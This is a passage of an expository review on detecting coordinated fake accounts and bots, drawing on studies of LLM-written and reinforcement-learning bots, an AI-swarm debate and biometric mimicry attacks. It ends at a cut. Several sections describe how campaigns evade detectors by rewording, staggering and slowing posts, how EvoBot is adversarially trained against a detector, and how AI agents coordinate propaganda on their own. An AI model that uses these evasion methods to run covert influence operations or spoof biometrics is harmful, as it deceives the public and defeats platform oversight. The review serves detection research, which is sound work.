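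A similarity network links accounts that post similar content. Suppose two accounts have each posted ten images, eight of which are the same. One common measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of shared images by the number of distinct images the two accounts posted, which gives 8/12, or 0.67. Two accounts with only one image in common would score 1/19, or 0.05. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) points out that such a network can connect accounts that have never interacted, so an operator gains little by keeping them from following each other.

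Pacheco and colleagues applied the image version to tweets about the Hong Kong protests. They kept the strongest 1% of links between accounts and found three groups, totalling 315 accounts, that posted images for or against the protesters. The program compared colours instead of web addresses, so it also matched slightly cropped or brightened copies.

Accounts that behave alike are not necessarily deceptive. In another test, the largest group on one day was 404 accounts that used the same sequences of hashtags. They were using an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf after fatal shootings. Share buttons on news websites can also make strangers post identical messages. Cresci notes that detectors can also miss bots, because a small, loosely coordinated group may leave too little evidence to find.

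In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested similarity networks on accounts that Twitter had tied to state-backed campaigns from China, Russia, Iran and elsewhere, and on ordinary users who had used the same hashtags at the same time. Networks built from one kind of behaviour, with thresholds from earlier research, reached average AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.61. The best thresholds raised these to between 0.52 and 0.72.

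Campaigns differed in their tactics, so no single behaviour exposed them all. Luceri and colleagues merged five similarity networks, linking two accounts if they were connected in any of them, and ranked accounts by how many well-connected accounts they were linked to. The ranking reached an AUROC of 0.84, and a classifier trained on known campaign accounts reached 0.95. An operator would have to avoid several kinds of similarity at once to evade the merged network. But both figures come from campaigns that Twitter had already caught, and those it missed may also be harder for researchers to find.

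### Rewording, staggering and slowing down

Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided that problem by creating the campaigns themselves. They took real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran in mid-2025, and added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data without posting anything online. Each invented channel imitated a real one. A language model wrote all of its posts, ten ordinary ones a day plus either one or four that pushed a fictional story.

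| What the detector compares | Campaign it finds | AUROC | Change by the campaign | AUROC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | all channels post the same words | 1.00 | each channel rewords the message | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | all post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | posts are spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | all post the same link | 1.00 | posts carry no link | about 0.5 |
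| Meaning | four campaign posts per channel a day | 1.00 | one vague campaign post per channel a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can reword posts, stagger them and drop links with almost no effort, and each tactic reduced the detector it was meant to evade to about chance. A detector that compares the meanings of posts was much more robust. It uses a model that represents each post as a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It found every campaign that published four posts per channel a day, however the channels worded or timed them.

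The detector's scoring formula helps to explain why slowing down works. For each pair of channels, it calculates

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts by the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five highest values of w. Suppose every campaign post matches one post on each of the other campaign channels. With four campaign posts among 14 a day, w is 4/14 and the score is 1.43. With one among 11, w is 1/11 and the score is 0.45. In one week that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured, a tenth of the real channels scored above 0.44, because news channels repeat one another's reports. A slow campaign therefore scores about the same as the most repetitive genuine channels.

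Because fakes were scarce, on average at most one of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the slow campaign, despite an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. In the harder version, where each channel restated the story in its own voice, a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of genuine ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 genuine ones, that threshold would give 8 correct flags and about 32 false alarms. False alarms fell on 27% of channels aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relayed the same sources were the most likely to be flagged.

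An operator who slows down sends three-quarters fewer messages in the campaign. The invented channels were only two weeks old, whereas real operations often use older accounts and may combine automated posts with human ones.

The detector's success also depended on how varied the genuine channels were. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced most of them with simulated channels run by a language model, the median channel's similarity score rose about fortyfold. The AUROC for campaigns posting four times a day fell to about 0.6, partly because the campaign channels also published more ordinary posts. If real channels come to rely on the same few language models, coordinated campaigns may become harder to detect even if they behave as they do now.

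### Borrowing reputation from reliable news

Some detectors judge a news post partly by who shared it. *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) studied detectors that represent Twitter as a network that links each user to every news post they have shared. A graph neural network combines a post's text with information about its sharers, including the other posts they have shared. A fake post can therefore look more reliable if its sharers also share reliable news.

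A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a detector gives each user a suspicion score from 0 to 1, averages the scores of a post's sharers and flags the post if the average is above 0.5. A fake post has five sharers, each with a score of 0.8, so its average is 0.8. Three of them then share enough reliable news to lower their own scores to 0.2:

(3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.44

The detector now passes the post, although nobody has edited it. If the post had 100 sharers, the same three accounts would lower the average only to 0.78, and 50 accounts would have to change before the post passed.

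This kind of link is easier to manipulate than the friendships that Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan prefer as evidence, because an account can share reliable news without anyone's consent.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In a direct attack, a controlled account with a good history shares the fake post. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the fake post then shares reliable ones. The main experiments used indirect attacks, which the researchers considered harder to notice. Attackers could add shares but not remove them, because a platform may keep a record of deleted ones.

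The researchers sorted the accounts, which came from real Twitter data, into three groups to represent the participants in a campaign. The numbers below are for Politifact, a collection of 581 posts about stories from the fact-checking site of that name, with 276,277 users and more than a million shares.

| Group | History of the chosen accounts | Cost and influence | Accounts | New shares per account |
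|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | one shared post | low | 100 | 1 |
| Cyborgs (partly automated accounts) | more than 10 shared posts | moderate | 50 | 3 |
| Paid workers | more than 20 shared posts, all reliable | high | 20 | 5 |

The attacker knew which type of network the detector used but not its internal values, and trained a surrogate of the same type. The attacker could also see the whole graph, including every share and which posts were fake. Each group then learned by reinforcement, trying actions and favouring those that led to rewards. After a round of sharing, all three groups received +1 for each target post that the surrogate misclassified and −1 for each one it classified correctly. Because all three received the same reward, each learned to make shares that helped the whole campaign.

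Their learning method, deep Q-learning, estimates the long-term value of every possible share:

Q(s, a) = R + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here, s is the current graph, a is a possible share, R is the immediate reward, and s′ is the graph after the share. The last term is the value of the best share that could follow, and γ makes later rewards count for less. A neural network estimates these values because there are too many possible combinations of accounts and posts to try them all. Each group chooses the shares with the highest estimated values.

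The table gives the share of fake Politifact posts that each type of detector labelled real after an indirect attack.

| Attack | Graph convolutional network (GCN) | Graph attention network (GAT) | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sharing | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Bots alone | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Cyborgs alone | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Paid workers alone | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| All three groups | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

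Learning which posts to share roughly doubled the success rate against all three detectors. Combining the groups raised the success rate against GAT and GraphSAGE but added almost nothing against GCN, where cyborgs alone reached 0.91. Wang and colleagues attribute GCN's weakness to its averaging of information from neighbours, because a few altered links can shift the average. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was harder to evade.

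On GossipCop, a larger collection of celebrity news, the combined attack on fake posts succeeded 64% of the time against GCN, 21% against GAT and 36% against GraphSAGE. In attempts to make GCN label real Politifact posts as fake, the learned attack succeeded 31% of the time and random sharing 33%. Direct attacks worked better than indirect ones against GAT but worse against the other two detectors.

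These rates count every misclassified target, and Wang and colleagues do not mention subtracting the errors that the detectors would have made anyway. GAT was wrong about 14% of Politifact posts before any attack, and its rate under random sharing is also 14%, so random sharing may have had no effect on it. Its 0.33 may also include errors it would have made without an attack. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.33 as the rate for fake posts that GAT was unsure about and 0.18 as the rate for the others, so the table may describe only the easier targets.

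### Why widely shared posts resist attack

Wang and colleagues also sorted fake posts by how many accounts had shared them. With ten paid workers on Politifact, success rates fell steeply as the number of accounts sharing a post rose.

| Accounts that had shared the post | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 100 or more | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

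The averaging example predicts this pattern, because a few accounts have less effect on a larger average. The detectors may also have made fewer mistakes about widely shared posts from the start, since those posts gave them more evidence. The published rates are not enough to separate the two explanations. Either way, a campaign is most likely to evade detection before a post spreads. If many ordinary users later share the post, the detector gains evidence that the operator does not control, but by then many people have seen it.

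A real operator would face obstacles that the experiment left out. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically know the graph because social media data are public, but a platform can also use private data, such as IP addresses, and an outsider would have to guess many of the labels. The detectors were trained on clean data and did not retrain or respond as the attackers learned, whereas a platform might notice dozens of accounts suddenly sharing the same reliable stories. The researchers also kept each user's text features fixed, even though new shares would change an account's history.

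The attackers may have had another advantage, because the paper describes no detector separate from the surrogates that supplied the rewards. If the researchers measured success on those same surrogates, the rates show how well the groups learned to mislead a model they had trained against, and a platform's own detector could be harder to evade. The role of the paid workers is also unclear. Wang and colleagues chose accounts that had shared only reliable posts, but they define an indirect attack as one by accounts that have already shared the target, which was fake in these tests.

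## Do fake accounts that adapt succeed, in experiments and in practice?

An adaptive account changes its behaviour to avoid detection. To succeed, it has to stay on the platform and influence people there. These aims can conflict, because behaviour that avoids detection may also fail to interest anyone. Experiments show that adaptive accounts can evade detectors that were not trained on similar accounts. There is much less evidence that they change anyone's mind, and most fake accounts that investigators find on real platforms have hardly any audience.

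### An agent rewarded for influence

In Wang and colleagues' study, attackers learned to mislead detectors on stored Twitter data. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement-Learning Based Covert Social Influence Operations*, instead released bots that learn on a working social network with human users. Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2021) had already modelled bots with reinforcement learning in *Socialbots on Fire*.

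Kumar and colleagues built a system in which one program, called an agent, controls 20 bot accounts. It reads the state of the network, including each account's followers, activity and opinions, and chooses what each bot does next. A bot can post a message with a chosen sentiment, like a post, follow someone or do nothing, and the agent can also activate an account from its reserve. The agent gains reward when a person follows one of its bots and when the opinions of accounts near the bots move towards the campaign's message. It loses reward when the platform's detector suspends a bot.

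These rewards can teach an agent to hold back. In an invented example, a burst of posts would earn 2 points of influence but carries a 30% risk of a suspension, which subtracts 10 points. The expected return is 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1, so the agent learns not to post. If the risk were 10%, the expected return would be +1 and the agent would learn to post.

The agents learned all this from simulated users before they interacted with any real ones. Each simulated user's opinion was a moving average, so every post the user saw moved it slightly towards the post's sentiment, but real people may not respond that way.

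Kumar and colleagues recruited 225 people in the United States and asked them to use DartPost, a research platform that resembles Twitter, for half an hour a day over five days. Only 86 took an active part, and 32 of those came every day. Four agents each ran a campaign. The topics were the government's response to COVID-19, a wealth tax, public health insurance and the safety of genetically modified food. Each agent began with five active bots and kept 15 in reserve to replace any that the platform suspended, so 80 of the 305 accounts were bots. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the agents successfully balanced influence against the risk of discovery.

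### Could people or programs find the bots?

At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected of being bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used these lists to compare people with detection programs. The study combined the participants' reports into a single verdict on each account, giving more weight to participants who had been more accurate. Among the detection programs, the classifiers BotBuster and RFS had been trained on older collections of Twitter bots, while the language models received only a few examples in their prompts.

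| Method | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, weighted by accuracy | 51% | 23% | 67% |
| BotBuster, trained on TwiBot-20 | 60% | 49% | 56% |
| RFS, trained on TwiBot-20 | 65% | 71% | 49% |
| RFS, trained on Caverlee-2011 | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 (70b) | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Mistral (24b) | 95% | 95% | 51% |

The third column is calculated from the other published scores. When trained on the older collection, RFS flagged every account, and 51% of its flags were right because about half of the accounts were bots. Most of the other programs flagged people about as often as they flagged bots. BotBuster did a little better, but its accuracy was only 56%, and on a test this small the measured accuracy could easily be four points above or below the true value.

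La Gatta and colleagues rely mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of bots caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 does not count the people a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so a useless detector can score well. RFS flagged everyone and scored 0.678, the highest F1 in the comparison. The participants and BotBuster both scored 0.582.

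The test sets were also unlike the platform. The programs' scores are consistent with a test on 156 accounts, 80 of them bots. La Gatta and colleagues write that they assessed the participants' verdicts on all 305 accounts, but the published scores are consistent with only 166 accounts, those of the 80 bots and the 86 people who took part. If 1% of a platform's accounts were bots, only about 2% of the accounts the participants flagged would be bots.

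Even the 67% figure overstates how well the participants did, because the weights came from their accuracy on the same accounts. La Gatta and colleagues intend the weights to represent a platform's records of how reliable each user's reports have been. Without them, flagging every account that anyone had reported would have caught 42 of the 80 bots and wrongly flagged 36% of the human accounts.

Accounts with more reports were more likely to be bots. Bots made up 47% of the accounts with one report, 63% of those with two, and six of the seven with four. But nobody reported the other 38 bots. The participants did not improve over the five days, although they never learned whether their reports were right.

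Comparisons between groups of participants are even less reliable. Those without a master's degree had an F1 of 0.542 and those with one had 0.068, but only 14 participants had no master's degree.

### Retraining and human reports

La Gatta and colleagues next retrained the programs on some of the DartPost accounts and tested them on the rest. They also combined the programs with one another and with the participants' reports.

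| Method after retraining | Bots caught | Share of flags that are right | Accounts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | 68% | 57% | 61% |
| RFS | 71% | 74% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 (70b) | 79% | 71% | 68% |
| Programs combined by weighted average | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| The same, with human reports | 68% | 87% | 80% |
| Meta Voting, with human reports | 75% | 74% | 76% |

Retraining raised the accuracy of RFS to 72%, from 47% for the version trained on TwiBot-20. The programs had therefore failed at first largely because the platform and its accounts differed from those in their training data. The bots' ability to adapt may have contributed, but the experiment had no comparison group of bots that did not adapt. The test of the retrained programs was also easy, because the same four agents ran the bots in both the training and the test data and had no chance to respond to the retrained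 programs.

Adding human reports helped only slightly, raising precision from 83% to 87%. The scores imply that the two weighted averages each caught 54 bots, with 11 false alarms when the programs worked alone and 8 when human reports were added.

La Gatta and colleagues report a larger gain for Meta Voting, which polls every possible subgroup of people and programs. They give its F1 as 0.801, but F1 cannot exceed the average of precision and recall, which they give as 0.741 and 0.746. The correct F1 is probably about 0.74, no better than the 0.749 that Llama reached alone.

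They also argue that people and programs find different bots, because before retraining they agreed on only about half of the accounts. But a program that performs near chance would agree with anyone about that often. In a further test, retraining the programs each day on what participants had reported so far raised one program's F1 by as much as 20% on one day but lowered it on others.

### Bots written by language models

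The DartPost agents chose from a short list of actions, but a language model can also write an account's profile, posts and replies. In *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini ran 1,000 invented accounts in a reconstruction of six Reddit news forums, alongside the records of 1,907 human users. The bots spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and hid it among ordinary comments on the news. Their activity matched statistics from real users, and the model chose which posts to answer.

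The table compares detectors' accuracy on these bots and on TwiBot-20, a collection of older Twitter bots.

| What the detector uses | Detector | TwiBot-20 | BotSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Wei and others | 71% | 51% |
| Text | RoBERTa | 85% | 68% |
| Profile and activity | best of four classifiers | 86% | 78% |
| Network of interactions as well | BotRGCN | 87% | 90% |

The text detectors were close to useless on BotSim, because labelling every account human would be right 66% of the time. BotRGCN, a graph neural network, did slightly better on BotSim than it had on the older bots. The bots could write like Reddit users, but they could still be detected by whom they replied to. That may be partly an artefact, because the human accounts were recordings and could not reply to a bot.

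In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train both the bot and the detector. Their bot, EvoBot, is a version of the Llama 2 language model trained in a repeating cycle.

1. The model, which has already practised on real users' tweets, writes several sets of tweets for the same bot account.
2. The detector estimates how likely the account is to be human with each set.
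3. Training makes the model more likely to write like the best-scoring set and less likely to write like the worst.
4. The detector retrains on the new tweets.

Before the first cycle, the detector's F1 was 0.851. After four cycles, the newest detector scored 0.550 against the newest bot, although it had been retrained in every cycle. Most of that decline came in the first three cycles. Kong and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a bot does best by behaving exactly as people do, which would bring the total variation distance between bot and human behaviour to zero.

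EvoBot had an easier task than a real campaign because it only had to sound like a certain kind of user. A campaign also has to keep repeating its message, and detectors can look for that repetition.

### Influence on simulated people

Neither of those studies tested whether bots that evade detection can persuade anyone. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured changes of opinion, but in a simulation of 1,000 campaign accounts and 10,000 civilians, all driven by a language model. It repeated each test 13 times with and without the campaign.

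A civilian's opinion in this simulation is a number from 0 to 10. When a civilian encounters a post, a language model judges the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness, and a formula changes the number:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's susceptibility × repetition weight × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

The campaigns raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. All three shifts were statistically significant, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain them. But Olejnik and colleagues chose the formula, and doubling its update rate would roughly double the change from each post. They state that their results are not estimates of real persuasion.

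Antonakaki and Ioannidis observed another kind of influence when they placed campaign channels inside a simulation of Telegram. In each of two runs, 15 ordinary channels restated the campaign's claims in their own posts, 46 times in one run and 31 in the other, but they rarely forwarded the originals. A detector that compared meanings then flagged 11 of the 15 as members of the campaign. It also flagged more than half of all ordinary channels, so this is weak evidence that detectors mistake persuaded users for campaign members, though the same mistake could plausibly happen outside a simulation. The channels that repeated the claims were language models, and how often they did so is a poor guide to how human editors would react.

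### The cost of seeking attention

To attract an audience, a campaign may have to behave in ways that detectors recognise. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, tested this with agents modelled on state-backed Twitter campaigns. Each agent chose the emotion of each post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a language model wrote the text. Some agents earned rewards for evading a detector, some for engagement (likes, shares and other reactions) and some for both. A separate model predicted the engagement, because no real users saw the posts.

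The table shows how each reward changed the agents' survival, meaning their chance of finishing a session without being flagged. The changes are in percentage points, relative to agents that only copied the real campaigns. All the agents faced the same fixed detector.

| Agent's starting point | Rewarded for evasion | Rewarded for both | Rewarded for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of real campaigns | +17 | +5 | −11 |
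| Already trained for engagement | +25 | +13 | +2 |
| Already trained to evade | +32 | +29 | −5 |

The most evasive agents waited longer between posts and retweeted less, as ordinary users do. The most engaging agent retweeted emotional posts about once a minute, compared with once every ten minutes for the copies. Known campaigns had behaved similarly, so the detector had already learned to recognize this pattern.

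Tian and Rizoiu conclude that seeking engagement makes an agent easier to catch. Their results support this for two of the three starting points, but the agent with by far the highest predicted engagement survived slightly more often than the copies did. An agent trained first to evade also gained some engagement while its survival fell by only three points. Seeking engagement and evading detection conflict, but how much survival is lost depends heavily on the habits an operator starts with.

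Training a detector on all of these agents cut the share of adaptive accounts it missed from 43% to 15%, with about the same false alarm rate. When Tian and Rizoiu then trained new agents against that detector, it still missed 18% to 23% of them.

### Campaigns on real platforms

In practice, people running fake accounts were imitating ordinary users before language models made it easy. Jacobs, Ng and Carley (2024), in *DET*, examined two covert Chinese bot networks that disguised their spam and imitated human interaction, though regularities in their behaviour suggested that software controlled them. Clemson University's *Digital Yard Signs* describes a network on X that only replied to other people's posts. Replying can get an account with few followers seen, because the reply appears under a post that already has readers. The network's replies typically got several dozen views each, and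 its accounts never answered anyone who replied to them.

Two Six Technologies' more recent *More Sophistication, Less Slop* compares pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Two Six is a contractor that analyses influence campaigns, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It found that the accounts halved their output and posted more slowly, and that more of the pro-Russia accounts fell silent for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep. Pro-Russia accounts also used a median of six languages, up from two, and the share of their original posts that included images more than quadrupled. The company thinks operators are using AI for translation and some of the images.

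These changes resemble what the evasive agents learned in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, but deliberate imitation is only one explanation. X may have removed the fastest accounts and left the slower ones for Two Six to find. Two Six's models also produce errors: on average, about one in seven of the accounts they flag is a false alarm, and they miss about one in six of those they should find.

The change, whatever its cause, brought few readers. The typical account received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, however, about 15 pro-Russia accounts had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. These accounts wrote much of the material that thousands of others repeated. Some of their likes and shares came from other fake accounts, but many came from real users.

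Size is also a poor guide to success. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that X identified 200 of them as posting in ways that could manipulate debate about American AI and energy policy. That is 0.1% of the network, so the total greatly overstates the size of the campaign against data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* adds that these accounts amplified posts by real Americans. This makes their influence especially hard to measure, because the opinions would have existed without the bots.

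Other companies have caught campaigns early. Meta removed operations from Iran, China and Romania in the first quarter of 2025 and said in its quarterly report that none had yet built an authentic audience, though this is Meta's assessment of its own enforcement.

In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Brandt describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a convincing research institute, with papers and a list of real experts who had never agreed to appear. The operation's social media posts reached few people. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, an investigation into AI-generated posts led the company to the institute's website, which contained copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts involved. A social media company would have had to catch the same operators without seeing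 how they used ChatGPT.

Low engagement suggests that most of these campaigns had little effect, but likes and shares are an imperfect measure of influence. People can be influenced by a post without reacting to it, or like it because they already agree. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare people who saw a campaign with similar people who did not.

### The debate about AI swarms

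Some researchers expect AI swarms to pose a more serious threat. These are groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, pursue a shared goal and adjust to how a platform and its users respond. Olejnik and colleagues warn that such accounts could create a false impression of consensus even while writing in different voices at different times. Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026) adds that the agents could tailor messages to individual users and learn from likes and views.

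Simulations support part of this warning. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated network in which ten AI agents promoted a fictitious candidate to 40 others. The results were consistent when the researchers expanded the network to 500 agents. The ten agents worked out how to coordinate on their own, but people had given them the goal, and their audience was also made up of AI agents.

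Field evidence is less alarming so far. Two Six Technologies found between 5,000 and 11,000 active fake accounts for each country in all three years, with no sustained growth. It concluded that operators were not widely using AI agents to create new accounts. They were reusing old ones instead. The company suggests that operators may lack the skills, or that X's defences may be good enough to stop them.

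*Do Bots Do It Better?* (Polychronis and Kogan, 2025) found that automated accounts in past state-sponsored operations did worse than human-run ones on every measure of success and mostly played supporting roles. Whether an account produced content or amplified it mattered far more than whether it was automated. Much of that automation was probably simpler than a current language model, so the finding may not apply to swarms.

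Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that automated networks that post text from language models exist. The dispute is over whether anyone runs them at scale with little human direction. A swarm that worked as critics fear would be hard to find, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence that such swarms don't exist than it would be for crude bots.

### Investigators study the campaigns they catch

The same difficulty affects almost everything researchers know about real campaigns. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. The researchers examined what the platforms had decided to take down.

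An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose 50 crude campaigns and 50 careful ones are running, and platforms catch 90% of the crude ones but only 20% of the careful ones. Researchers then have 45 crude campaigns and 10 careful ones to study.

| | Known campaigns | All campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are crude | 82% | 50% |
| Average reach, if crude campaigns reach 1,000 people and careful ones 5,000 | 1,727 | 3,000 |
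| Share caught by a new detector with the same strengths | 77% | 55% |

In this case, the known campaigns make operators look less successful, and detectors more successful, than they are. But the known campaigns could also overstate operators' reach. If platforms mostly notice campaigns that attract attention, the ones they miss may be even less popular than the ones they catch.

Detectors that learn from known campaigns can fail on new ones even when nobody is trying to evade them. Tian and Rizoiu tested detectors that use the text of posts, the way posts spread, or both. The average F1 was between 0.84 and 0.92 when the training and test accounts came from the same country or group, but between 0.52 and 0.55, barely above chance, when they came from different ones. Every campaign came from Twitter's archive of operations it had already exposed, so the drop for undiscovered campaigns could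 be larger.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by creating the fakes themselves, as Kumar and colleagues did on DartPost, or by buying them. Since 2019, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has tested platforms by buying fake engagement from commercial sellers, so it knows which fakes a platform misses as well as which it removes. The centre's *Social Media Manipulation 2024* concludes that operators can escape detection by splitting a large campaign into very small ones, using several sellers and acting only sporadically. In a later manipulation-for-sale experiment, summarised by Small Wars Journal, sellers were moving from mass spam to a small number of credible comments inside real conversations. However, these tests cover only manipulation that is for sale, and a state with its own staff and long-established accounts may be harder to catch than a commercial seller.

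## Can a person learn to type, swipe, walk or speak like someone else?

With a little practice, many people can copy someone else's typing or swiping well enough to pass a behavioural check, at least for a few seconds. Most attempts to copy someone else's walk have failed.

### The argument from hidden features

Behavioural biometrics measure how someone performs an action. Touchalytics, one of the three swipe-recognition systems described earlier, computes 31 features of each swipe, including position, duration, speed, acceleration, curvature and finger pressure. SilentSense also measures how the phone shakes and turns in the hand. As Khan and colleagues recount, the designers of both systems argued that attackers could not learn features that are invisible to a bystander, such as how hard a finger presses, by watching. Touchalytics' designers also set aside attackers who have the victim's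 raw touch data, because they thought collecting it would require malware. Khan and colleagues replied that a coworker could collect it by asking the victim to read an article on the coworker's own phone.

Similar claims are still common. In *LABBA*, a paper on recognising people by the way they blow on a phone, Halim, Chekole and Zhou (2026) list greater resistance to spoofing as an advantage of behavioural biometrics, though they also list mimicry as a threat.

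The argument overlooks how detectors combine features. Suppose a detector adds up ten deviations, as the password model does, and rejects any total above 15. A stranger who deviates by 2.5 on every feature scores 25. An imitator who cuts the seven visible deviations to 0.5 but leaves the three hidden ones at 2.5 scores

7 × 0.5 + 3 × 2.5 = 11

and passes without having copied any hidden feature.

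### Copying a swipe

Khan and colleagues tested the argument in 2016. They recorded the swipes of 55 people, filmed nine of them, and paid 32 people to act as attackers, with a bonus for each success. Each attacker had eight victims. The attacker watched videos of four of them swiping, and for the other four trained with an app that compared each swipe with the victim's and suggested one correction at a time. The attacker then had to get a set of eight swipes accepted while searching for a fact in a text or a particular picture of a cat, and could try again after failing.

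| System | False accepts, zero-effort impostors | Attacks that succeeded after watching | Attacks that succeeded after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchalytics | 0.4% | 75% | 81% |
| LXG | 4% | 78% | 82% |
| SilentSense | 0.2% | 92% | 91% |
| All three | | 84% | 86% |

The table exaggerates the contrast because the first column counts single attempts, while the other two allow retries. About 73% of the successful attacks by people who had watched a video worked on the first attempt. That is about 61% of all attacks by this group, still far above any of the zero-effort rates.

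Nine in ten successful attackers had studied the video for less than two minutes. When ten attackers had to wait a week and rely on handwritten notes, they still succeeded in 80% to 90% of cases. The difference in success rates between watching and training was not statistically significant. About 15% of the attacker-victim pairs never completed the training, which would account for nearly all the failures in the training group.

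A stricter threshold would not have helped much. Khan and colleagues replayed the recorded attacks at a setting that rejects the owner 35% of the time instead of 20%. The attacks' success rate fell from 84% to 77% for attackers who had watched the owner and from 86% to 83% for those who had trained.

### Which features are easy to copy?

Touch pressure and swipe duration were among the easiest features to match, even though pressure is the standard example of a hidden feature. Curvature, speed and acceleration were the hardest. They also varied most between people, so attackers started further from the victim's values. Position was easy for some attackers and hard for others, perhaps because some observed more carefully.

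A detector that relied more on speed and acceleration might therefore resist imitation better. But the training app gave no feedback on either, because the researchers thought the corrections would be too hard to understand. The experiment shows that people do not pick up these features by watching, but it did not test whether they could learn them from feedback.

Attackers could often imitate a victim without knowing which features the phone measured. Khan and colleagues told ten new attackers only that the system checked how the victim touched and held the phone, and the attackers succeeded against 50% to 80% of victims, depending on the system. After the researchers explained the features and let those who had failed try again, the success rates were 75% to 85%.

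Attackers may not need to know which system they face. Khan and colleagues took swipes from successful attacks on one system and ran them through the other two, set up to protect the same victim. On average, 76% of these attacks passed, ranging from 71% to 84%. The systems measure many of the same features, so someone who has learned to swipe like the victim can match most of what each one checks. However, the attackers never tried the other systems themselves, and replaying only attacks that had already worked may overstate the rate.

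### Copying typing on a computer keyboard

In *I can be You* (2013), Tey, Gupta and Gao had already trained people to imitate typing. Their detector used the same formula as the password model described earlier, but fewer kinds of timing. First, 84 attackers typed a password 200 times without seeing how the victim typed it. A week later they practised for 30 to 45 minutes with a program that showed, after each attempt, how their timings differed from the victim's averages.

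| Share of attempts accepted | Easy password | Harder password |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the victim's timings | 24% | 20% |
| During practice, all attempts | 47% | 29% |
| During practice, best 20 attempts in a row | 63% | 42% |

The middle row is a safer guide than the bottom row, which Tey and colleagues emphasise because the full record includes early experiments and bored typing. The bottom row uses each attacker's best run, which partly reflects luck. Someone with a constant 47% chance of acceptance over 200 attempts would typically have a best run of about 14 in 20, or 70%. In the middle row, the increase for the harder password is small enough to be due to chance.

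The program did not show attackers how consistent the victim was on each key, since an attacker with only a few recordings could not estimate this well. Its practice score therefore weighted every timing equally, while the detector gave more weight to the victim's most consistent ones. The practice score was only moderately correlated with the detector's score, and 16 attackers did worse after practice. A poor surrogate model can mislead an attacker in the same way.

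The researchers then chose 14 of the best attackers, gave them complete information about the victim, offered a bonus and allowed them up to two hours. In their best runs, the detector accepted 99% of attempts. That figure describes selected people at their best, but an organisation trying to break into an account could also select its best imitator. Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem. For one victim, the researchers calculated that the equal error rate would rise from 20% to 70% against the trained attackers.

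An earlier experiment by Rundhaug, which Tey and colleagues describe, was less successful. Feedback brought 21 typists only 9.7% closer to their victims' typing patterns, and Rundhaug concluded that imitation was difficult. Tey and colleagues gave more specific feedback, which may explain the difference, but their attackers also had other advantages, such as a different practice schedule.

### Why practice was not enough on a phone

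A touchscreen records where and how a finger lands as well as when. Khan, Hengartner and Vogel (2020), in *Mimicry Attacks on Smartphone Keystroke Authentication*, attacked a system that computes 24 features for every pair of keys. That sounds like far too much to imitate, but many of the features depend on one another. For example:

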